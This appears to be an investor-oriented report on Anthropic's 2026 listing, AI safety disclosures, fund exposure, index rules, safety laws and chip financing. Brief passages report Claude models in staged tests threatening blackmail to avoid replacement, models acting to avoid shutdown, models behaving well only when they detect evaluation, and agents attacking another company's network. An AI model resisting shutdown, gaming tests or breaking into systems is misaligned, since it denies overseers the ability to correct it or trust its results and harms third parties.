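Press accounts conflict on whether Anthropic says self-preserving behaviour has already occurred or only might. IBTimes UK reports that the warning about "behaviour resembling blackmail" concerns future systems and does not allege that Claude behaves this way today. IBTimes Australia, relying on other reports, writes that some models have already acted to avoid being shut down.

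This difference matters because of the ruling against Alphabet. In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which Claude models, facing replacement, threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The tests were staged and the results were public, so a court might decide that investors already had the information. But an investor who read only a warning about future models would not learn that researchers had already seen this behavior in tests.

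### What Anthropic says about pausing

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new flagship model by more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The company also suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training environments. These pauses show that it will sometimes accept a delay. But the longest one was meant to protect the model and other trade secrets from theft, which Anthropic would want to do for purely commercial reasons, so it is weaker evidence that the company would stop for a danger that threatened only other people.

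Anthropic warned that pauses could delay revenue, and that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious rivals. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A short delay would cost much less than that share of revenue, because customers would keep using the existing models. A long delay could do serious harm if a competitor released something better.

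At the ceremony opening Anthropic's first day of trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe and under human control, WGCU reports. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as much less firm. By his account, Anthropic commits to having outside evaluators inside the company, but will slow down further only if the rest of the industry does too.

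Investors should give more weight to the prospectus than to the speech. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement but not remarks made after the sale. A court would also probably consider Amodei's promise too general to sue over. He and the other founders control a majority of the votes, so ordinary shareholders could not force them to keep the promise.

### Safety spending and tests that models recognise

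In September, Reuters reported on a confidential draft of the prospectus that Anthropic published in October. In the draft, Anthropic conceded that its models may be aware when someone is evaluating them, which limits what the company can learn about their safety. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass and still act dangerously in ordinary use, so even honest test results are less useful to an investor.

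The draft also described safety work as "resource-intensive" but gave no spending figure, according to Hindustan Times. It had about 80 pages of risk factors, compared with 93 in the public prospectus, so Anthropic evidently revised the text. Investors should check the prospectus before attributing either point to it.

Elsewhere, Anthropic put safety work at about 6% of its AI research computing, based on one sampled week in July, according to Hindustan Times. If half of its $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 had paid for AI research, safety's 6% share would be about $270 million, or 1.6% of revenue. This is only a rough illustration, because the share that went to research is an assumption, one week may not be typical, and safety researchers' salaries would be extra.

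An investor could ask Anthropic to publish the percentage every quarter, using a fixed definition of safety work. Outsiders would still disagree about how much is enough, but they could see whether the percentage fell as the company grew.

### SpaceX's shorter list

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026. Risk factors take up about 38 of the 277 pages in its prospectus, or 14%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. Those 38 pages also cover rockets and satellites, so the share about xAI's risks must be smaller still.

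Investors can learn little about how dangerous a developer is from the number of pages it spends on risks. xAI published a shorter list of risks than Anthropic but scored lower in the summer's AI Safety Index, with 0.65 to Anthropic's 2.66. Investors who treated a long list as a bad sign would reward developers for disclosing less.

The materiality test also requires less disclosure from a developer that belongs to a large group. An AI incident that cost $5 billion would take 5% of the value of an independent developer worth $100 billion. SpaceX was worth about $1.75 trillion when it listed, so the same incident would take about 0.3% of its value. SpaceX's lawyers could more easily conclude that the incident was immaterial, even though it would do the same harm to the public. The same problem applies to Google DeepMind and Meta's AI business.

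A fund can ask SpaceX to report xAI's safety framework, incidents and test results separately, as if xAI were its own company. The fund can model its questions on Anthropic's prospectus.

### What Anthropic's share price shows

Anthropic first planned to charge between $70 and $78 a share but settled on $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to WGCU. At the closing price, buyers of the 956 million shares the company sold had a paper gain of about $13.5 billion.

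The warnings did not deter enough investors to leave shares unsold, but investors may have taken some of the risks into account by insisting on a lower price. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion before the sale, according to CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. But the concerns investors raised with Anthropic's advisers were mostly financial, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. They mentioned unsettled markets, already having too much money in AI, the political backlash against data centres, and doubts about when the big cloud companies would profit from AI.

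Much of what Anthropic warned about was also known already. Its executives had talked about catastrophic risk for years, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Investors may therefore have considered the danger long before the strong first day of trading.

Even an investor who fully believes the warning about existential risk may have no financial reason to stay away. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade, and that otherwise Anthropic's shares will double and a bond will gain 50%. The investor loses everything in the disaster whichever asset they choose, so only the other 90% of cases affect the choice, and in those the shares do better. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's own bonds and shares. Only an investor who thinks buying the shares makes the disaster more likely, and cares about that, has a reason to refuse.

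The price also reflects the views of optimists more than those of pessimists. Only about 5% or 6% of the company's shares were on sale, so a minority of enthusiastic investors could buy them all. People who thought the shares overpriced could mostly only decline to buy, because selling borrowed shares is difficult in the first days of trading. The economist Edward Miller described this effect in 1977. Large orders, such as the investment firm Altimeter's request for $5 billion of shares, the biggest in its history, can also exaggerate demand, because investors in a popular offering often ask for more than they expect to receive.

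Some buyers may have seen the warnings as a reason to invest. Anthropic presents itself to business customers and investors as the responsible developer, and an investor who expects AI to be dangerous might prefer it to less careful competitors.

In September, after Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion of market value in two days because traders expected less spending on chips. Prices recovered partly because Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman said their companies would not cut investment. Investors in suppliers thus seem to see a slowdown as bad for their investments, which is a problem for anyone who hopes pressure from financial markets will lead developers to pause.

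A weak offering would not have stopped Anthropic's work quickly. The company already had $146.6 billion in cash and other liquid assets, according to Asianet Newsable, and its compute contracts commit it to heavy spending for years. Anthropic did not earmark the proceeds for safety, saying only that it would use them for "general corporate purposes". First-day gains may also not last. SpaceX's shares rose from $135 to more than $200 after its listing, then fell as low as $108.

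### SEC policy and false claims about AI

At the end of 2025, the SEC had no disclosure rule specific to AI and relied on its general rules about material information. That December, its Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance under which companies would say how they define AI, explain how their boards oversee it, and report AI's material effects on their operations and products. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, preferred to rely on the existing rules. Even the committee's proposal would not have required developers to publish the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

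Listed companies must also report certain events between their regular filings. One is a material cybersecurity incident, which a company must disclose within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and information, so a listed developer might not have to report it if its agents broke into another company's network.

The SEC has punished several companies for false claims about AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed to feed its clients' data into an AI system it had not built. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the privately held shopping company Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They alleged that his supposedly automated app relied on workers to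 complete purchases by hand.

These cases concerned exaggerated claims about what AI could do, not about how safe it was. A case over safety would be easiest to bring if the company had made a specific claim that someone could check, such as "We test every model for cyberattack skills before our staff use it," rather than a general one like "we take safety seriously." Nate's case also shows that fraud law applies to private developers, so investors in a private funding round have reason to ask for specific safety claims in writing.

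### Safety reports required by California, New York and the EU

Some governments require developers to report on safety whether or not they sell shares to the public. These duties apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they directly concern harm to the public. But the most sensitive reports go to officials, and investors may never see them.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | What a fund could do |
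|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; the main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | The public, through safety frameworks and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services, for incidents and internal risks | Compare a developer's framework with its conduct; ask whether it has reported any incidents |
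| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | The public, for safety frameworks; a state office, for incidents | Check that the developer tells New York and California the same thing |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the most capable ones | The European Commission's AI Office; businesses that build on the models; the public, for a summary of training data | Ask for the parts of a safety report that the developer can share |
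| EU Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation | Asset managers, pension providers and other sellers of investment products | Their clients and the public | Report its own AI holdings and compare them with other funds' |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, explain any material change to it within 30 days, and publish a report when it releases a new advanced model. The developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is closer to a ban on false safety claims than anything in the SEC's rules.

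The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a model's misconduct counts mainly if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, would probably qualify only on the second ground. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

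The law caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The law is therefore more useful to investors as a source of information than as a financial threat. A fund could save each version of a developer's framework and ask the company to justify any promise it has weakened.

New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's but generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so funds should not base a screening policy on either law surviving unchanged.

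The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Many developers have chosen to comply through a code of practice, which requires them to send the office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They must publish summaries of these documents only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

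The EU can impose far larger fines than the American states, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, so the maximum would have been roughly $138 million. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone was $33.2 billion, which would raise the maximum to about $1 billion. A fine of that size could be material to shareholders, so the company might have to mention the underlying safety problem in its securities filings, even if the problem would not otherwise be material.

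### What European funds must report about themselves

The EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation requires disclosures from investors instead of developers. Asset managers covered by the regulation must explain how they take into account sustainability risks, which are environmental, social or governance events that could reduce an investment's value. A fund that promotes environmental or social characteristics, or has sustainable investment as its objective, must also tell clients how it pursues those aims and report on the results.

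Large managers must also publish data on the harm done by the companies they own. The standard indicators for companies include greenhouse gas emissions, violations of international guidelines on business conduct, and weapons such as cluster bombs. None of the mandatory indicators concerns AI safety. A fund that put a tenth of its money into AI developers without safety frameworks might therefore report only their carbon emissions and the number of women on their boards.

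In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the current system with three categories of sustainable fund and dropping the requirement for fund managers to report on the combined harms of all their holdings. The changes would make funds easier for savers to compare but would not add a test for AI.

A fund can disclose more than the regulation requires. It could publish the percentage of its assets held in AI developers that score below a chosen safety minimum, including parent companies such as SpaceX and Alphabet. For example, a fund with 4% of its assets in SpaceX, 3% in Anthropic and a minimum score of 2.0 would report 4%, because only SpaceX falls below that minimum on the index's summer scores. Savers could then compare funds on AI safety without reading prospectuses, if the funds used the same rating and counted indirect holdings the same way.

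## Ownership records and hidden holdings

A saver whose fund does not report its AI exposure can try to work it out from ownership records. This is fairly easy for listed shares but much harder for private funds, which venture capital firms such as Spark and Menlo used to finance Anthropic for years before it listed.

### Looking up a fund's holdings

The saver can start with the fund's own list of investments. US mutual funds and exchange-traded funds report every holding to the SEC on Form N-PORT, including shares in private companies, and the public can read a quarter-end list about two months later. The saver has to search the list for parent companies, such as SpaceX and Alphabet, as well as developers. Special-purpose vehicles are easier to miss because their names may not mention the company whose shares they hold.

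Asset managers with at least $100 million in US-listed shares also file Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The first forms to cover Anthropic are due in mid-February 2027. Each manager reports its clients' shares as a combined total, so a saver can see that the manager holds Anthropic but not whose money bought the shares.

Ownership usually can't be traced through a pension fund's private investments. California's public records law requires public pension funds to disclose which private funds they have invested in and how much they have committed, but lets them withhold the names of the companies those funds own. The Rutgers list likewise names a Spark fund but not Anthropic. Private pension funds don't have to answer public records requests.

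Developers' own filings don't reveal much about their investors either. A private company's Form D does not list them. Anthropic's prospectus discloses only two significant shareholders, Amazon and Alphabet, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic did not have to name holders of less than 5% unless they were selling shares in the offering. At the offering price, 5% of the company was worth about $55 billion, so even a very large pension fund's stake could go unmentioned. For smaller holders, the public depends on press reports, which have put the investment firm ICONIQ's stake at about $17 billion and the amount invested by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, at more than $4.5 billion.

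In June, before the listing, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon did not disclose its percentage stake and that estimates ranged from the mid to high teens. The final prospectus listed the stake as 14.6%.

### Tracing pension money to AI companies

In 2026 four organisations that work on corporate conduct and human rights looked for pension money in 32 companies whose generative AI has actual or intended military uses. The organisations (Empower, the Business and Human Rights Centre, Open MIC and Heartland Initiative) found links to at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future*. The funds' members include teachers, nurses and firefighters.

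The pension funds are linked to the companies through private funds, whose general partners usually contribute less than 5% of the money. If a general partner bought shares in one of the 32 companies, the pension funds invested in its fund helped pay for them.

Business and Human Rights Centre's *Are pensioners funding the militarisation of AI?*, a set of questions and answers accompanying the research, explains how the companies were chosen. The researchers used broad criteria and public evidence, such as company websites and news reports. They included Anthropic, OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril because these companies had contracts or agreements with the US Department of Defense. They included DeepSeek because investigative reporting linked its technology to military or intelligence use, and Thinking Machines Lab because of announcements that one of its senior advisers had joined the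 US Army Reserve. The researchers invited all 32 companies to respond, but none responded publicly.

A pension fund therefore counts as linked whether its money went to a company that builds weapons or to one with an adviser in the military reserves. Anthropic also counts, although the Pentagon penalised it for refusing some military uses. Investors who worry about losing control of AI rather than about war would need a different list. They would probably keep OpenAI, xAI and Mistral, drop Anduril, and decide separately about Cerebras and SambaNova, which make AI chips.

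Open MIC's *Anthropic and Washington* describes all 32 companies as privately held. The "mostly" in the questions and answers is correct, because Palantir has been listed since 2020. The researchers focused on private companies because investors find them harder to check and cannot file shareholder proposals with them. That focus leaves out Google and Microsoft, whose military work the briefing discusses at length. If they had counted index funds' holdings in those two, almost every large pension fund would have had a link.

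The researchers took their data on investors from Preqin, a company that sells information on private funds. Because the amounts invested are mostly secret, they counted the funding rounds that each investor had "likely" joined. They do not explain how they matched pension funds to those investors, which is an important gap because a general partner often runs several funds. A pension fund that joined Spark's third growth fund has no stake in a company that only the fourth fund invested in, but a search for "Spark" would connect them.

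Two clarifications in the same document show how such data can mislead. The insurer Transamerica pointed out that it had sold its corporate venture portfolio in 2021. The researchers also had to explain that by SAP they meant the software company, not Sapphire Ventures, a separate investment firm with a similar name.

### What a link proves

A correct link shows that some of a pension fund's money reached a company, at least for a time, but not how much. For example, a pension fund with $20 billion in assets might commit $40 million to a $1 billion venture fund, which then spends $50 million on shares in an AI developer. The pension fund supplied 4% of the venture fund's money, so its part of the investment is $2 million, or 0.01% of its assets. The study would count this pension fund the same way as one that had put $200 million into the developer directly.

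A link also doesn't show what the pension fund knew. According to the briefing, savers "appear to be unknowingly funding" military technology. That is probably true of most teachers and nurses, but it is less clear for the staff who manage their pensions. General partners normally tell their limited partners in confidence which companies a fund owns, and an investor who joined Menlo's special-purpose vehicle for Anthropic knew what it was buying. But a pension fund that committed money in 2020 may not have known that the general partner would later choose an AI developer, and may have had no right to object.

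Even investors who know a company's name may not know how the military uses its products. The Business and Human Rights Centre surveyed ten large venture capital firms and two startup accelerators, and only one of the twelve said it checks for human rights problems before investing. If general partners don't ask about military uses, their limited partners are unlikely to hear about them.

The total of 182 could be too low, because Preqin cannot track every commitment, or too high, because some matches may be out of date or involve the wrong fund. The organisations do not say how many pension funds they checked, so we cannot convert the total to a percentage. It is more useful as a reason to ask questions than as a measure of exposure. A pension fund can resolve most of those questions by asking each general partner which fund holds the company, when it bought the shares, and what they are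 worth now. The study recommends contract terms that would require general partners to report military uses as well.

### Exposure through Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft

A fund can calculate how much of Anthropic it owns through Amazon and Alphabet. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists both companies' stakes, using Anthropic's final prospectus. Amazon owns 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company, and Google owns 1.77 billion, or 13.4%. At the offering price of $83, the stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

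The percentages apply to shares Anthropic has already issued, which The Tech Portal values at about $1.1 trillion. The more familiar figure of $1.5 trillion also includes shares Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees or holders of its convertible notes. Multiplying 14.6% by $1.5 trillion therefore overstates the value of Amazon's current shareholding by more than a third.

A fund's indirect exposure through one parent company is

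Indirect exposure = w × (S / M)

where w is the amount the fund has invested in the parent, S is the value of the parent's stake in the developer, and M is the parent's own market value.

A $10 billion fund that excludes Anthropic could still hold $400 million in Amazon and $500 million in Alphabet. On 16 November, Amazon was worth $2.79 trillion and Alphabet $3.49 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

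| | Fund's holding | Value of Anthropic stake at $83 | Stake as share of parent's market value | Fund's indirect exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $400 million | $161 billion | 5.8% | $23 million |
| Alphabet | $500 million | $147 billion | 4.2% | $21 million |
| Total | $900 million | $308 billion | | $44 million |

The fund still has about 0.44% of its money in the company it excludes. This figure changes quickly. Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). At that price, the exposure would be about $64 million if Amazon and Alphabet were still worth what they were in mid-November.

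If Amazon converted all its convertible notes, it would hold a total of 3.48 billion shares. It cannot do so now because it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. The notes still gain value when Anthropic does, so a cautious fund might count them as shares. The fund's exposure would then be about $62 million at the offering price and $91 million at the December price.

The holding that the fund avoided may have been smaller than any of these amounts. The fund owns about 0.014% of Amazon and of Alphabet. Anthropic's public sale came to $93.5 billion, so the same fraction of its freely tradable shares would be worth only about $13 million at the offering price. Excluding Anthropic would thus remove $13 million of exposure and leave $44 million in place.

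The direct holding will make up more of the fund's exposure as more shares become tradable. Most existing holders agreed not to sell all their shares for up to 180 days, and the founders and larger holders for up to 365 days. If every share except Amazon's and Google's eventually traded freely, the direct holding would grow to about $114 million at the same price. Excluding the company would then remove most of the fund's exposure.

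The fund could also sell Amazon and Alphabet, but it would give up $900 million of holdings to avoid $44 million of Anthropic. A compromise is to exclude any company whose stake in an unacceptable developer exceeds, say, 5% of its own value. This rule would exclude only Amazon at the offering price but both companies at the December price, even if neither had bought another share. A rule based on what the parent does would be steadier. The fund could, for instance, object when a parent buys newly issued shares, as Google did in the private placement alongside Anthropic's public offering.

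Owning Amazon stock gives the fund no vote at Anthropic, because Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are all nonvoting Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Amazon's shareholders could still press Amazon to use its commercial relationship with Anthropic to influence the company.

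The same calculation is less reliable for OpenAI. The Business and Human Rights Centre calls Microsoft's stake "significant" but gives no figure. Microsoft put it at roughly 27% in October 2025, after OpenAI changed its corporate structure. In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. If that valuation includes the new money and Microsoft bought none of the new shares, Microsoft's stake fell to about 23%, worth just under $200 billion. The stake would be larger if Microsoft took part in the round, and smaller if OpenAI has issued more shares since. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, a fund has to rely on Microsoft's own reports.

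### How index rules make funds buy a developer

When an index provider adds a developer to an index, funds that track the index have to buy the developer's shares or risk falling behind the index. MSCI added Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, and FTSE Russell will add it to several of its indexes on 21 December, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*.

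Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, before trading opens on 21 December. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the index, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026).

Anthropic qualified under a "Fast Entry" rule that took effect in May. Under Nasdaq's (2026) index methodology, a newly listed company qualifies if, at the end of its seventh trading day, its total value would rank it among the index's 40 largest members. Nasdaq announces the decision after the tenth day and normally adds the company after the fifteenth. Anthropic's seventh day was 30 November, which was also the cut-off for the index's annual reshuffle, so Nasdaq scheduled Anthropic's addition and the reshuffle for the same morning. The previous rule required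 three full calendar months of trading, so Anthropic could not have joined before March 2027.

The conditions for entry cover where the company is listed, its industry, how heavily its shares trade, and whether it is bankrupt or about to leave the exchange. They don't cover its conduct, so a developer that scored an F in every domain of the AI Safety Index could join as quickly as Anthropic did.

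Nasdaq limits how much of a new company the funds that track its index must buy. If less than a third of a company's shares trade freely, Nasdaq bases the company's weight on three times the value of those shares. In its FAQ on the rules, Nasdaq (2026) gives the example of a $1 trillion company with 6% of its shares, worth $60 billion, available to trade. Nasdaq would weight it as a $180 billion company, or about 1% of the index. Funds with $600 billion would have to buy $6 billion of its shares, a tenth of those available.

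CNA's *Anthropic seen joining Nasdaq 100 in annual reshuffle, J.P. Morgan says* reports that J.P. Morgan expects index funds to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives a lower estimate of roughly $6 billion, including $4.5 billion by the Invesco QQQ fund. Nasdaq's method points to the higher figure. The shares that Anthropic sold to the public were worth about $136 billion at the price on 3 December. Three times that is $409 billion, which would have been about 2.3% of the index in March, and 2.3% of $800 billion is about $18 billion. This calculation is rough because the index's total value has changed since March.

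None of that money goes to Anthropic, because the funds are buying existing shares. But the purchases support its share price and counteract sales by investors protesting against the company. If J.P. Morgan is right, a pension fund that sold $1 billion of Anthropic shares in December would be selling into a market where index funds had to buy almost 13 times as much, regardless of the company's safeguards.

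Some investors objected to the faster timetable while it was still a proposal. *Letter Type B*, a form letter sent to the SEC, argued that the three-month wait gave the market time to settle on a price. Nasdaq replied that very large companies are already well known and that heavy trading would establish a price sooner. It also cut its proposed multiple of freely traded shares from five to three. Anthropic's first two weeks of trading partly supported the objection. Its shares jumped on the first day, fell below the offering price and then rose nearly 50% from their lowest close. A longer wait would also have let investors see how the company behaved after listing before index funds had to buy.

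The same rules apply to compute suppliers. In June, Nasdaq (2026) added five companies to the index, including CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI. J.P. Morgan expects CoreWeave to drop out in December. If it does, index funds will have bought and sold its shares within six months without anyone considering which developers it serves.

A large asset owner can avoid buying a risky developer's shares through an index fund by paying a manager to run a separate account that tracks the index but excludes certain companies. An individual saver usually has to move to a fund that tracks a different index. Both should check whether the alternative excludes only the developer or also the companies that own large parts of it.

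## Financing and visibility of cloud and chip suppliers

Investors who keep shares in cloud and chip companies can press them about which AI developers they serve and on what terms. As with coal, lenders may have more influence than shareholders, because each new data centre tends to need a new loan or bond, and lenders can set conditions before lending.

### How companies pay for data centres and chips

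Large technology companies traditionally paid for their data centres themselves, according to Fortune's *Meta’s $27 billion bet* (2025). They now also raise large sums from investors. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, roughly doubling its debt, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Alphabet completed a share sale in mid-2026 that aimed to raise $85 billion for Google's AI infrastructure, according to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*.

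Asset managers and insurers also lend directly to companies, which is known as private credit. In June 2026, Apollo (2026) announced a $35 billion financing for a special-purpose vehicle that leases chips to Anthropic. Apollo's funds led the financing with Blackstone and several banks. The chips are TPUs, which Google designs and Broadcom helps produce.

The debt has three layers. Banks bought about $6 billion at one percentage point above the US government's borrowing rate, other investors bought $24 billion at 5.75%, and the last $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. According to 董's *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, if Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle sells the chips and Broadcom covers any shortfall on the first two layers but not the third. At 8.5%, interest on the $24 billion would be $660 million a year higher. Broadcom's promise is worth less than that, because part of the gap in rates compensates investors in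 the third layer for being repaid last.

The Paypers reports that lenders went ahead without early access to the accounts Anthropic was preparing for its listing. Some potential lenders did turn the deal down, but their objection was to receiving interest on money that the vehicle would draw only gradually. The buyers of the 5.75% notes included Athene, Apollo's insurance business, so people who save through its annuities may be helping to pay for Anthropic's chips.

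In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a similar deal for $63 billion. Lenders with the first claim on the chips are to provide about $43.5 billion of it, according to two people quoted in Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026). If the chips sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom has promised to pay the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion, and lenders without its protection would lose the other $16.5 billion.

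The two deals could cost Broadcom up to about $72 billion. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies but has warned that several such deals in a short time would increase its risk. A fund that excludes Anthropic but holds Broadcom's shares or bonds could therefore still lose money if Anthropic fails.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic's October prospectus names its main suppliers and describes how far it has tied itself to each. Tom’s Hardware compiled the amounts.

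| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased TPUs) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google and other TPU providers | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
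| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly |
| AMD | More than $20 billion expected | From 2027 | Only after a serious breach by AMD |

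The October version left the total blank. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the 2 November amendment put it at $895.4 billion and the 10 November amendment at $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Some payments run until 2045. The table does not add up to the total because it mixes minimums, maximums and estimates, and leaves out deals that Anthropic did not describe.

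These amounts change quickly. In the confidential September draft, the deal with SpaceX's AI business was worth up to $84.5 billion and the deal with Microsoft $31.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Within a month the two deals had grown by almost $50 billion. Investors assessing a supplier's exposure to Anthropic therefore need the latest amendment.

Anthropic has to pay several suppliers whether or not it uses what it ordered. Under the terms described in Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, if it spent only $90 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it would still owe the remaining $20 billion. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. These commitments give Anthropic a strong reason to keep releasing models that sell. They give it a weaker reason to keep training new ones, because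 it could use chips freed by a training pause to serve existing customers, who it says want more computing power than it has.

### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Seven chip and cloud companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside its public offering. Google and Nvidia were to invest $10 billion each, AMD $2.5 billion, Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft $1 billion each, and TSMC $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*, which attributes the breakdown to the prospectus. However, Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* reported that Anthropic had not given a breakdown. Google was partly fulfilling an earlier promise to invest, according to the filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO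 Round*, so not all of the $26 billion was a new commitment.

At $83 a share, $26 billion buys about 313 million shares, or 2.4% of Anthropic. The shares carry no votes, but the $26 billion is more than a third of what Anthropic has to pay under its compute contracts in the following year, and several of the buyers are suppliers under those contracts.

Suppliers have also offered Anthropic loans. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion toward its chip leases, about a quarter of the $161.2 billion Anthropic owes on them. The standard interest rate is 9%. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the debt into shares at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of debt would convert into shares worth about $1.18 billion. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in portions of $5 billion, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a target for computing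 capacity.

Suppliers already attach conditions to their funding for AI developers and check whether the developers meet them, but these conditions reward growth. Amazon could in principle hold back a $5 billion portion of its funding for Anthropic until an independent tester had examined the company's latest model, but that would delay Amazon's own sales.

### What outsiders can read about Meta's Hyperion data centre

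In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital financed Hyperion, a data centre in Louisiana, through a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor. Blue Owl took 80% and Meta kept 20%. The vehicle sold about $27 billion of bonds. The bond manager Pimco bought $18 billion of them, and BlackRock bought more than $3 billion.

Meta rents the whole site. Meta says that its leases initially last four years, with options to extend, and that it has promised a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value. This arrangement keeps the debt off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds pay 6.58%, compared with about 5.5% on similar Meta bonds, which adds roughly $290 million a year in interest.

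Meta would be unlikely to abandon a data centre because some investors excluded AI companies. It accepted a financing cost more than one percentage point higher in exchange for flexibility and accounting benefits. Berk and van Binsbergen's formula gave a rise of only about a tenth of a percentage point if investors with 20% of capital excluded all AI companies.

| Document | Who can read it | What it covers |
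|---|---|---|
| Meta's announcement and annual report | Anyone | Length of the leases, the guarantee, Meta's largest possible loss |
| S&P's rating and webinar | Anyone, though full reports may need a subscription | Likelihood that the bonds pay |
| Filings with Louisiana's utility regulator | Anyone, apart from confidential parts | Power supply and ownership |
| Bond funds' lists of holdings | Anyone | Some of the bondholders |
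| Offering document for the bonds | Large institutions invited to buy | Detailed terms and risks |
| Leases, guarantee and bond contract | The parties and, at least in part, the bond buyers | Exact duties and remedies |

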